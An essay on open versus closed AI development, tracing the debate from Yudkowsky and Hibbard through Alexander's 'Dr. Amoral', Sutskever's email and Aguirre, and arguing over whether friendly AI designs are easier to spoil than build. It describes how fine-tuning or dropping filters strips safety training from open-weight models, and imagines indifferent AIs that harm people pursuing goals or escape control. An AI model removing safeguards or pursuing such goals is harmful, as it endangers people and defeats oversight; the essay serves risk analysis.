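# Open and closed development of advanced AI, and whether a friendly design is easier to spoil than to build

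## What can be released, and what friendly means

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much of their work they publish. A few release everything that went into a system. Others release a finished model that anyone can run and alter, and some only let outsiders send questions to a model that stays on the company's own computers. Since the early 2000s, people who expect AI to become very powerful have argued over which of these practices is safest. Some have long argued that publishing the design of an advanced AI helps hostile and careless developers more than careful ones, partly because they think a design with good values is easier to spoil than a bad one is to repair. Opponents reply that secrecy is dangerous too. The two sides often mean different things by "open", "design" and "friendly", so these words need defining first.

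### The parts that a developer can publish

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he knew of no academic work that had addressed the question directly. A developer can be open about its source code, its science (the ideas and algorithms), its data, its safety techniques, its systems' capabilities and its own goals, and it can share some of these while withholding others. Openness is therefore, in his words, "not a binary variable, but a vector". As an example of extreme openness, Bostrom imagined a laboratory with webcams and microphones always running, so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings.

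The parts differ in how much work they leave to the recipient. A research paper leaves nearly all of it. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the researcher Viktoriya Krakovna pointed out that people can struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from a published description, because so much depends on fine settings and hardware. Code and data bring the recipient closer to a working system. Safety techniques are a separate case, since a developer can publish them without releasing any system. Goals and capabilities are facts about a project rather than parts of it. Krakovna classes goals as "strategic" information, along with timelines and the membership of ethics boards, and papers, data and code as "technical". Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and long run. He was much less sure about openness in code and science, because of how it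 might affect a race between developers.

His list omits weights, which people now argue about most. A present-day model is a network of simple processing units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights that result are just files, so anyone who downloads them, or steals them from a company that keeps its model closed, skips that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model. A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall weights that strangers already have. Hosting sites can take a model down, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, puts a real barrier in front of casual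 users but doesn't stop a motivated person from finding a copy elsewhere.

### Open source, open weights and transparency

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some people think this definition is too lax because it accepts a description of data that the developer cannot share. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the phrase "fully open source" for releases that include the complete training data.

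Olmicro, a family of five small language models that the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is a good example of a full release. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the models, the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots taken during training, which researchers can use to see when a given ability appears.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), about a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The difference in openness between Kimi and Olmicro is fairly typical of large and small releases.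 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe the formal definition requires. So the dispute over whether powerful models should be "open" is nearly always about weights.

Developers can attach licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such terms as hard to enforce and treats strangers' access to the weights as the more pressing concern.

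Transparency means openness about what a system is for, how it works and who governs it, and a developer can offer much of it without releasing anything that runs. Krakovna suggested publishing the code for a system's objective function, which scores outcomes and so sets what the system aims at, while withholding the code that does the optimising. The public could then check whether the objective reflected society's values reasonably well without getting the code that pursues it. A developer can also release a model without being fully transparent, since a person who downloads its weights doesn't learn from them what data it was trained on.

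Closed models vary in how much access they give outsiders. The scale that Bengio and colleagues use starts with models that outsiders can't use at all. Next come models available through chat applications, then through programming interfaces, and then through services that let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. These customers can change the model's behaviour within limits, but they never receive the weights.

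### Friendly and unfriendly AI

The term "Friendly AI" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines it as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition has no upper limit, so it also covers systems far beyond human ability.

Yudkowsky defined a friendly AI by its conduct, not by any particular mechanism inside it, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He left the content of good conduct partly open, remarking that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, though his own quick summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He did not mean obedience either, since his ideal system would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that was.

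An AI can fall short of this in different ways, one of which is being indifferent to people. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine whose makers ask it to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The machine turns the whole Solar System into computing equipment for the job, killing everyone. It does this without hostility, because people are in the way of a goal that doesn't mention them.

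An AI can be malicious, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky called this the "Evil Hollywood AI". He thought that writers who expect it are mostly projecting human psychology onto machines, since selfishness is a product of evolution and an AI need not have it. If he was right, a malicious AI is more likely to be built on purpose than by accident.

An AI can also obey a bad user. Only the user has ill will, and the AI helps to write a virus or plan a fraud just as it would help with a tax return. Because Yudkowsky defines friendliness by actions, such a system is unfriendly whenever its user is, however pleasant it is with everyone else.

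Almost all the present-day evidence about open models concerns this last case. Bengio and colleagues class it as "malicious use", and put systems that slip out of anyone's control under "malfunctions". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of the risks listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. That may be correct, but it means that a good deal of today's literature is about a different danger from the one that worried people in 2001. A model that will now answer questions about explosives has lost a safeguard without acquiring a goal of its own.

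### How a trained model gets its behaviour

Developers train present-day models rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises ones that they don't. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from this stage. The operator may then add filters that block harmful questions and answers.

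Neither kind of safeguard holds up well against someone who has the weights. The filters are separate software, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. The trained-in habits are in the weights themselves, but the holder can remove them the same way they were put in, by fine-tuning the model on examples of it complying. There is some reason to expect this to take little training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically lays a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model underneath, so that a little further training revives them. This finding is about abilities and doesn't settle whether a model's values are an equally thin layer, which is important for the claim that friendly designs are easy to spoil.

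Fine-tuning also has legitimate uses. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training. But a developer deciding whether to release weights also has to consider what others could turn the model into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments of the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning, and acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to estimate this rigorously.

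### From written goals to trained weights

"Design" meant something different when the debate began. The subtitle of Yudkowsky's book was *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*, and he had in mind a goal system that programmers would work out and build deliberately. Fifteen years later Bostrom was already writing with deep learning in view, but Krakovna could still treat the objective function as source code that a developer might publish separately from the rest. She also warned against releasing all the code for an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability in all areas), because anyone with enough computing power could then run it. This view treats the code as the AI itself. Today the training code is of limited use to someone without the data and a very large budget. The weights will run on fairly ordinary software, but they contain no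 readable line that states the goals.

This matters because parts of the old argument depend on the old picture. If the goals sit in one readable module, spoiling a friendly design might take only a few altered lines, though the person altering them would have to understand the program. Someone who fine-tunes a model needs only examples, not that understanding, but they have no single line to change and can't be certain what else will change along with the target. I don't think anyone could work out which job is easier by reasoning alone.

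 The experiments on trained models bear on it directly, and they bear on hand-written designs only by analogy.

The setting has changed as well. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that might improve itself far past the human level very quickly, so that a single design, good or bad, could decide the future. The Singapore Consensus describes open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by several months, so anyone who misuses an open model does so when other people already have stronger ones. An argument for secrecy could be sound in one setting and weak in the other.

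### Careful, careless and malicious recipients

A developer that posts weights on a public site cannot choose who downloads them. It helps to sort the recipients by how they behave.

Careful recipients test what they receive, keep its safeguards or replace them with adequate ones, and accept some delay and expense to do so. They include academics who need the weights to study a model's inner workings, security teams that run a model on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities in their software, and developers who adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect and then check that it still behaves well.

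Careless recipients mean no harm and don't check. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. A firm could train a model on its own harmless customer records and make it less safe without finding out. Careless recipients also miss repairs, because the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, while the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

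Malicious recipients remove the safeguards on purpose. They can also pass the altered model on, so one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones. But running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

The careless recipient has changed the most since the early debate. Bostrom worried about a rival developer that was close to building advanced AI and unwilling to accept any safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance. Today's careless recipients are a much larger and more ordinary group, mostly businesses adapting someone else's model, and each could do less damage.

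## The argument that release helps the hostile and the careless most

The idea of Friendly AI predates the worry about who might receive an AI design. In July 2001 a mailing-list member asked why the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, did not invite open-source programmers to help. Yudkowsky's reply (2001) gave only practical reasons. He said that open source suits projects people already understand, and that an open-source project is hard to start without running code that does something interesting. Open source also relies on a loosely distributed team, and he expected an AI to need a very close one. He had once planned to open-source the AI itself, and he raised no safety objection to doing so.

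### Hibbard and Yudkowsky in 2003

The safety argument began to develop two years later, in a dispute about regulation. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist in Wisconsin, argued that the Institute had ignored politics. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the corporations and governments that owned those computers to choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit and governments would choose military power. He thought well-meaning researchers couldn't prevent this, because their ideas would reach wealthy organisations through publication, sale or seizure. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate.

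Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He agreed that Hibbard's corporations were dangerous but gave a different reason. To build an AI that really maximises its owner's profits, he argued, somebody has to know how to give an AI a goal and have it come out as intended. He thought that anyone who knew this could just as well give the AI fair values, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "small and mean". An owner without this knowledge would switch on a machine that did something nobody had asked for. Yudkowsky wrote that friendliness "cannot be brute-forced", but enough computing power might still produce an AI that its makers didn't understand, so such owners might well succeed in building one.

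Most of the later argument depends on that contrast between capability, which people might reach without understanding it, and safety, which they can't. Neither man was writing about whether to publish, though Hibbard came closer. In his answer of 11 May 2003, he noted that nobody had managed to keep important algorithms secret for long, and predicted that powerful organisations would get the essential ones whatever happened.

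Hibbard and Yudkowsky were closer to each other than their tone suggests. In a message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard warned that even "generally well-meaning institutions" might fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives. This resembles the accident Yudkowsky warned about, except that Hibbard added a motive. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Hibbard quoted in that message, thought they differed mainly over the speed of the transition. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff (they called it a "hard" one), a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too quick for others to respond to. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and any such jump, which would leave time for regulators to act.

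### Dr. Good, Dr. Amoral and OpenAI

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that promised to make its work available to everyone. Within a week the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) wrote *Should AI Be Open?*, which is still the best-known case against such openness.

He begins with a parable in which some elites in 1920 fear that one nation will monopolise atomic weapons, so they pay physicists to find a bomb that needs no uranium. The physicists succeed, and anyone who knows the principles can build the bomb from the engine parts of a Model T Ford. But if the builder gets a detail wrong, it explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

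The journalist Steven Levy had asked OpenAI's founders whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong villain, since anyone able to use the first superintelligence for his own ends, good or bad, would already have solved the hardest problem. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. The hope had been that Dr. Good would win anyway because the best researchers would all be on his team. But suppose Dr. Good discovers the basic principles and publishes them while he is still doing the safety work. Dr. Amoral can then download them and run an AI immediately, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace of AI research.

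Alexander wrote that openness makes good sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because it stops a single owner from gaining too much power, which was the founders' reason for it. But he thought that a fast takeoff combined with a hard control problem was likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh that benefit.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent a link to the essay to Musk, one of the people it was about, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour. His email, which appears in full in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, restates the essay's argument without countering it: if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes things easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware".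 He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later in a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, after Musk had sued the company. The email was its answer to the charge, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI had an interest in releasing the email, but it fits with the founders' other correspondence in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Three weeks before the launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In March 2016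 another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted a reply to a magazine's fact-checker conceding that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. So the founders of the laboratory most associated with openness accepted the argument against openness almost from the start, at least for the last stages of the work. Sutskever was summarising Alexander, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the argument is sound.

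### The premises

The argument can be set out in five premises.

1. A release reaches everyone, and nobody can recall it.
2. A recipient can cheaply drop or spoil whatever makes the design safe.
3. A developer who skips safety work finishes sooner.
4. At least one recipient will spoil the safe part or skip the work.
5. Nobody else can contain the result.

If all five are true, publishing the design leads to a catastrophe that a careful developer might have avoided by keeping it closed.

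No one in the early debate stated the argument in full. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the fullest recent version in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025). Writing about downloadable models, he argues that any widely released AGI would soon be running without restrictions, because someone with the skill to remove them would want to, if only for fun.

| Premise | Yudkowsky, 2003 | Alexander, 2015 | Sutskever, 2016 | Aguirre, 2025 |
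|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaches everyone, no recall | Does not discuss it | States it | Assumes it | States it |
| 2. Safe part cheap to drop or spoil | Does not discuss it | Does not need it | Does not need it | States it |
| 3. Skipping safety saves time | Assumes it | States it | States it as a condition | Assumes it |
| 4. At least one taker | States it as a risk | States it | Assumes it | States it |
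| 5. No containment | Expects it, from a fast takeoff | States it, given a fast takeoff | States it, given a fast takeoff | States it, even for a gradual loss of control |

The premise in the second row, that a friendly design is easy to spoil, is now the most familiar part of the argument, yet of these four only Aguirre relies on it, citing how easily fine-tuning strips the restrictions from today's models. Alexander didn't need the premise, because his Dr. Good publishes before the safety work is finished, so there is nothing for Dr. Amoral to remove.

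Sutskever's condition, that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, resembles the second premise, but it compares the work of building two systems from scratch, whereas the modification asymmetry is about turning one finished system into the other. A friendly AI could be very hard to build and also hard to corrupt, just as a bank vault is harder to build than a garden shed and also harder to break. Someone who accepts Sutskever's condition still needs a separate reason to believe that friendly designs are easy to spoil.

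### The villain and the careless recipient

Two arguments share these premises, one about malice and the other about carelessness, and they need different things to be true.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt state the argument about malice quite fairly, although they were building an open-source AGI themselves. They write that unscrupulous people could take publicly developed concepts and tools and privately turn them into AGIs with selfish or evil purposes. This requires a recipient who is both hostile and skilled enough to make the system serve him. If the published design is friendly, he must spoil it first, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise. The third matters much less, because a hostile recipient with a finished design may be in no hurry.

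In 2003 Yudkowsky found it "extremely implausible" that anyone who wanted to take over the world had the depth of understanding to build a real AI. That claim is about people who start from nothing, and publication weakens it because anyone who downloads a finished design benefits from its makers' understanding without having to acquire it. He then needs to know only enough to change the goal without breaking the rest. So someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about would-be conquerors could still have good reason to keep a finished design away from them.

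The argument about carelessness applies even when no one means harm or deliberately modifies the system. Dr. Amoral runs an unfinished system as he found it, and he may sincerely expect it to go well.

The 2003 exchange gives an example of how that could happen. Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard's draft of 29 May 2003 proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed (he guessed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) must start with human happiness as its only value. Human experts would train the machine to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected, in a passage quoted in Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003, that an AI could satisfy this goal with quintillions of microscopic mannequins, and would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard answered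 that an intelligent machine would build up a richer picture of human happiness, including family, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He added that his wife's happy voice was one of his own simple values, yet he had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's reply gives a reason to think the machine would know what makes people happy, but less reason to think it would pursue that rather than the facial expressions it had learned to score. But suppose the question were still open and both men had a working AGI. Yudkowsky would have left his switched off. Hibbard cared about safety enough to draft a law about it, but he was the more confident of the two and might have had his design approved and turned it on, which would have decided the matter for everyone.

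Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a general problem. They consider several people who all want only the common good, and who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on his own judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is best. Everyone's estimate of the benefits contains some error, and one favourable estimate is enough for the step to happen, so the most over-optimistic person decides. Five laboratories could all be as conscientious as Dr. Good and still each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them launches it is 41%.

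The problem could arise even if nobody published, through leaks or independent discovery, though publication would bring it about sooner. Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) describes a situation in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. The conditions she lists as making this more likely include safe AGI being considerably harder to build, individuals getting much more computing power, and organisations being bad at keeping software secret.

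Carelessness is a strong reason not to publish an unfinished design, but a much weaker reason to withhold a finished friendly one. The easiest thing for a careless recipient to do is run the finished system unchanged, which keeps its safety intact. He has to change something to make it unsafe. He might remove a safety method because it slows the system down, or damage it without noticing, as Tse and colleagues say can happen when a firm fine-tunes a model on harmless data. So once the safety work is done, the second premise matters for careless recipients too.

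### At least one taker

The fourth premise sounds almost too obvious to need defending, since the world contains a lot of people. The arithmetic behind it is simple. If each holder of a design has a probability *p* of misusing it, and the holders act independently, then the chance that none of *n* holders does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

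If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one misuse is about 3% with three holders and just under 10% with ten. It passes 50% at 69 holders, reaches 63% at a hundred, and is above 99.99% at a thousand. None of these people is especially dangerous, and it would be reasonable to trust any one of them with the design if nobody else had it.

John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, adds time to the formula. He asks how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members could end it, and his *p* is a probability per year that covers folly and ineptitude as well as hate. The exponent becomes the number of holders multiplied by the number of years, which keeps growing because a release cannot be recalled. With three holders and a 1% chance per year for each, the combined chance reaches 45% after two decades. Sotos roughly estimated how many people might one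 day be able to misuse some future genetic technique by counting the authors who had published at least five papers on such techniques in eight years, which came to about 180,000. If each had one chance in ten million per year of ending civilisation, his formula would give an even chance of it happening within about 39 years.

Nobody has measured *p* for an AI design, and the answer depends heavily on it. If *p* is one in ten thousand, a hundred holders give a total of only 1%. The formula also assumes that the holders are independent and equally able, and both assumptions are doubtful.

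Recipients of the same design read the same documentation and warnings, and if the design has a hidden flaw, they all have it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design tempts people into misuse. If it does, each holder has a 10% chance of giving in. Otherwise, nobody misuses it. Each holder's overall probability of misuse is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred misuses it is now only 10%, because nine times out of ten the whole group is harmless. Differences between the holders raise this chance instead. Sotos points out that if a single capable person is certain to act, everyone else's restraint makes no difference.

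| A hundred holders whose probabilities average 1% | Chance that at least one misuses the design |
|---|---|
| All of them misuse it or none does | 1% |
| A shared 10% chance that the design is tempting | 10% |
| Independent and identical | 63% |
| One certain to misuse it, the rest certain not to | 100% |

An average of 1% is therefore compatible with almost any answer. When people talk about releasing something to the whole world, they are probably thinking of one determined person. The last row is closest to that case, and the average hardly matters there. The first two rows fit honest mistakes better, since people with the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

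Holders can also take account of each other's decisions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't afflict agents as such, and that many people, or at least some firms, already behave in a way that avoids it. A careful laboratory that sees several others decline to launch a similar system can take that as evidence that it has missed something. This is somewhat reassuring about Dr. Good and his colleagues, but not about Dr. Amoral, who isn't looking for evidence that he should stop.

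The assumption of equal ability is even weaker. Goertzel and Pitt observe that the many existing terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous technical knowledge that is already public. They think this is because most people who join such groups cannot turn published research into working systems, but they admit that nobody can say how far this protection extends. Sotos makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Their designs are comparatively well known, but he counts only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, as able to end civilisation with them, because that takes the weapons and the means to deliver them as well as the designs.

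The formula should therefore count only the holders who could actually do the harm. If only five out of a hundred could, the 63% falls to about 5%. If those five are wealthy organisations of the kind Hibbard thought nobody could keep a secret from, they would obtain the design whether or not its developer published it, so release would add almost nothing to the risk. Alexander's parable obscures the need for resources because its bomb is made of car parts, which any household can get. Sutskever's email makes that need clear, because the unscrupulous person it describes has an overwhelming amount of hardware, which very few people had in 2016.

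However, ability grows as computing power gets cheaper. Hundreds of organisations may be able to run a design a few years after only five could, and by then nobody can take it back. Unlike a bomb blueprint, an AGI would also supply much of the skill its user lacks. Aguirre describes it as a nuclear physicist, a virologist and a software security expert in one. Terrorist groups may have failed to use what is in the textbooks because they had nobody like that to help them.

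## Why breaking a friendly design might be easier than building one

The argument against publishing a friendly design works only if someone can ruin an AI's values while leaving its abilities intact, and if fixing an equally able AI with bad values would take far more effort. The fact that a watch is easier to smash than to make doesn't support this, because a smashed watch no longer works, and an AI broken in the same way would be of little use to someone who wants to do harm.

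### Two costs

The modification asymmetry is the claim that turning a friendly design into an unfriendly system takes far fewer resources than turning an equally capable unfriendly design into a friendly one, provided both changes roughly preserve capability. This condition rules out spoiling a design by deleting half the program or repairing a dangerous AI by making it too incapable to hurt anyone.

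Nobody in the early debate seems to have put the claim in this form, so it is a reconstruction from several sources. In the closest passage of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised companies to derive all of a program's goals from a single top goal, because programmers could always break such a system up into independent drives later, whereas "the converse would be a lot harder". This was advice on software architecture, meant to keep commercial products upgradeable, and he wasn't discussing what a thief might do with them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, supplies the idea that good values are fragile. A commenter on the forum post *The genie knows but doesn't care* also came close, arguing that an AI needs much more intelligence to make itself safe than to do harm, and gave the example of doctors who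 bled their patients with the best of intentions.

*R* depends heavily on what counts as effort. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also thought that friendliness might require deep understanding, even compared with creating an AI. If he was right on both points, *R* is modest for a repairer who already knows what to do and enormous for one who doesn't. The asymmetry would then be mostly a difference in how much the repairer and the person who spoils the design have to know.

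### A small target

The main reason to expect the repairer to need more knowledge is that good values may be a small fraction of all the values an AI could have. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If that is true, making an AI more intelligent does not by itself narrow the range of goals it might have.

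They also argue that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine that maximised the satisfaction of people's preferences could alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easiest to supply. The theory sounds decent, but it allows this because it sets no limits on changing what people want.

One reply is that an AI might need only a small core of human morality, since cultures and generations have differed widely in their values. Yudkowsky argues in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that an AI could have most human values and still produce a terrible future. An AI that had every human value except novelty, for example, might fill the solar system with minds that each repeat a single highly optimised, satisfying experience and never do anything else. Nobody in this future would suffer, but most people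 would be horrified by it.

The example shows that some omissions are disastrous, but not that most are. People who disagree about whether freedom matters more than well-being might each regard a future built on the other's ranking as flawed but liveable. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that it is unclear what would count as a core value. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a forum post by a software developer, gives another reason to doubt that the target is so tiny. Evolution was not at all friendly, yet it produced humans, who give up some resources to protect endangered species. A superhuman AI that spent a very small share of its effort on charity could be the best thing that ever happened to us. Evolution is only one case, and the humans it produced have also wiped out species, but it is the only case there is of an unguided process producing general intelligence.

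Goertzel had a different complaint, which *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* tries to answer. He objected that people who thought AGI projects like his would probably end in disaster kept offering him "irrelevant statements about random minds". Developers don't choose a mind at random, so the rarity of friendly minds is weak evidence about whether they will build one. The post accepts this complaint as fair, but argues that an AGI with a friendly-looking goal system, a roughly human-like architecture and a caring upbringing would still have a very large chance of turning out unfriendly.

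Goertzel's point is a good one about people who build or repair a design, because they are aiming at a result, but it has less force for careless changes. If friendly designs are rare, a blind change will often make a friendly design unfriendly but will almost never make an unfriendly one friendly. Yudkowsky made a similar point about an AI that rewrites itself, in the discussion under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 forum post that Sotala helped write. He argued that over a billion modifications, any independent chance of damage to the goals adds up to near-certainty. If each modification had a one in a hundred million chance of damaging the goals, they would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. An unfriendly AI that drifted in the same way would be unlikely to become friendly.

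### Twenty parts that must all be right

Suppose a friendly design has twenty parts, all of which must be right, and its builders have a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the builders have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting all twenty right, so they will probably fail even though they are very good at each part. Someone who receives a successful design can spoil it by breaking any one part.

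These figures hold only if one fault spoils the whole design. If the design still works with one faulty part, the builders' chance of success rises to 74%, and to 98% if it still works with three.

Tolerance also changes how hard it is to spoil a friendly design and to repair an unfriendly one. If each part is a dial with ten settings, only one of them right, an unfriendly design with its dials set at random has eighteen wrong on average. The table assumes that the repairer knows the right settings.

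| Faulty parts the design can tolerate | Builders' chance of success | Dials the spoiler must turn | Dials the repairer must turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | 74% | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 92% | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 98% | 4 | 15 |

So a modest amount of tolerance nearly guarantees success for careful builders and cuts the gap between spoiling and repairing from eighteenfold to less than fourfold. It helps a repairer much less if they don't know the right settings. Twenty dials have 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and even when three faults are harmless, only about one in 118 trillion is friendly, so a repairer would almost never find one by chance.

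A lot then depends on how the repairer can test his work. If he can check each dial separately, he needs at most 180 changes to find all the right settings. If he can only switch on the whole system and see whether it is friendly, he has to search the full set of combinations, and with a powerful enough AI he may not survive the first failure. The small target is therefore much more worrying if a fast takeoff rules out trial and error.

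Assuming the parts are independent can also be misleading. If all twenty depend on one insight that the builders have a 95% chance of getting right, the whole design has a 95% chance. Yudkowsky's plan in 2001 was closer to this than to a list of twenty rules. He wanted to give the AI the mental processes people use to arrive at their moral philosophies, so that it could find and correct its programmers' mistakes. He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would have to make the right decisions with false information, deliberately introduced bugs and moral biases, and half its mind shut down. An AI that passed would be very hard to spoil by accident.

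A friendly design that corrects itself after random faults might still be easy to spoil on purpose. Someone with the full design can look for the part that its self-correction depends on and introduce a fault there.

Small errors in many parts can also add up. The same software developer points out that in many dimensions a sphere fills only a tiny fraction of the cube around it. Suppose each of twenty parts can be off by any amount up to some limit. The cube contains every design whose parts are all within that limit, and the sphere contains those whose combined error is within it too. The sphere holds 79% of the designs in the cube when there are two parts, but only about one in 40 million when there are twenty. Nobody knows whether human values respond to errors in this way, but if they do, twenty teams could each deliver acceptable work and still end up with an unacceptable whole.

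### Someone who holds both designs

Someone who has both a friendly design and an unfriendly one, with the same architecture and capability, can compare them and copy every difference from one to the other. If a thousand lines of code differ, he has to change a thousand lines to turn either design into the other, so *S* equals *R*.

This is a serious objection to treating the asymmetry as a property of the designs themselves. Spoiling a friendly design must be easier than restoring one because of what people know. There are so many ways to be unfriendly that a spoiler can find one without a design to copy, but a repairer needs either a friendly design to copy or the knowledge to produce one.

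Publishing a friendly design therefore makes both spoiling and repairing easier, since spoilers get a design to alter and repairers get the one they lacked. Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of friendliness from the intelligence needed to apply it and the intelligence needed to accept that friendliness is necessary. Publication removes the need to invent the theory. That greatly helps a well-meaning developer who is stuck, but it doesn't help Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who never accepted that he had a problem.

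Yudkowsky wanted the knowledge to spread. In 2001 his institute hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other AI projects, including commercial ones, build friendliness into their systems. This person would not take part in the institute's own development work, so that they could sign other companies' confidentiality agreements.

Copying the difference works only when the two designs are similar enough. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky compared adding friendliness to an AI that wasn't made for it to making Google Maps play chess with its route-search algorithm. He thought anyone who studied the problem closely would give up on plug-in friendliness because it would look harder than building the rest of the AI. If he was right, a published friendly design mainly helps people willing to abandon their own design and start again from the published one. A company that has spent billions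 on its own design may not be willing to do that.

Publishing unfinished work on friendliness could also do harm. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that researchers may first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal they give it, and may take much longer to work out which goal to give it. Anyone who published between those two steps would show others how to build an AI that pursues any goal before researchers knew which goal it should have.

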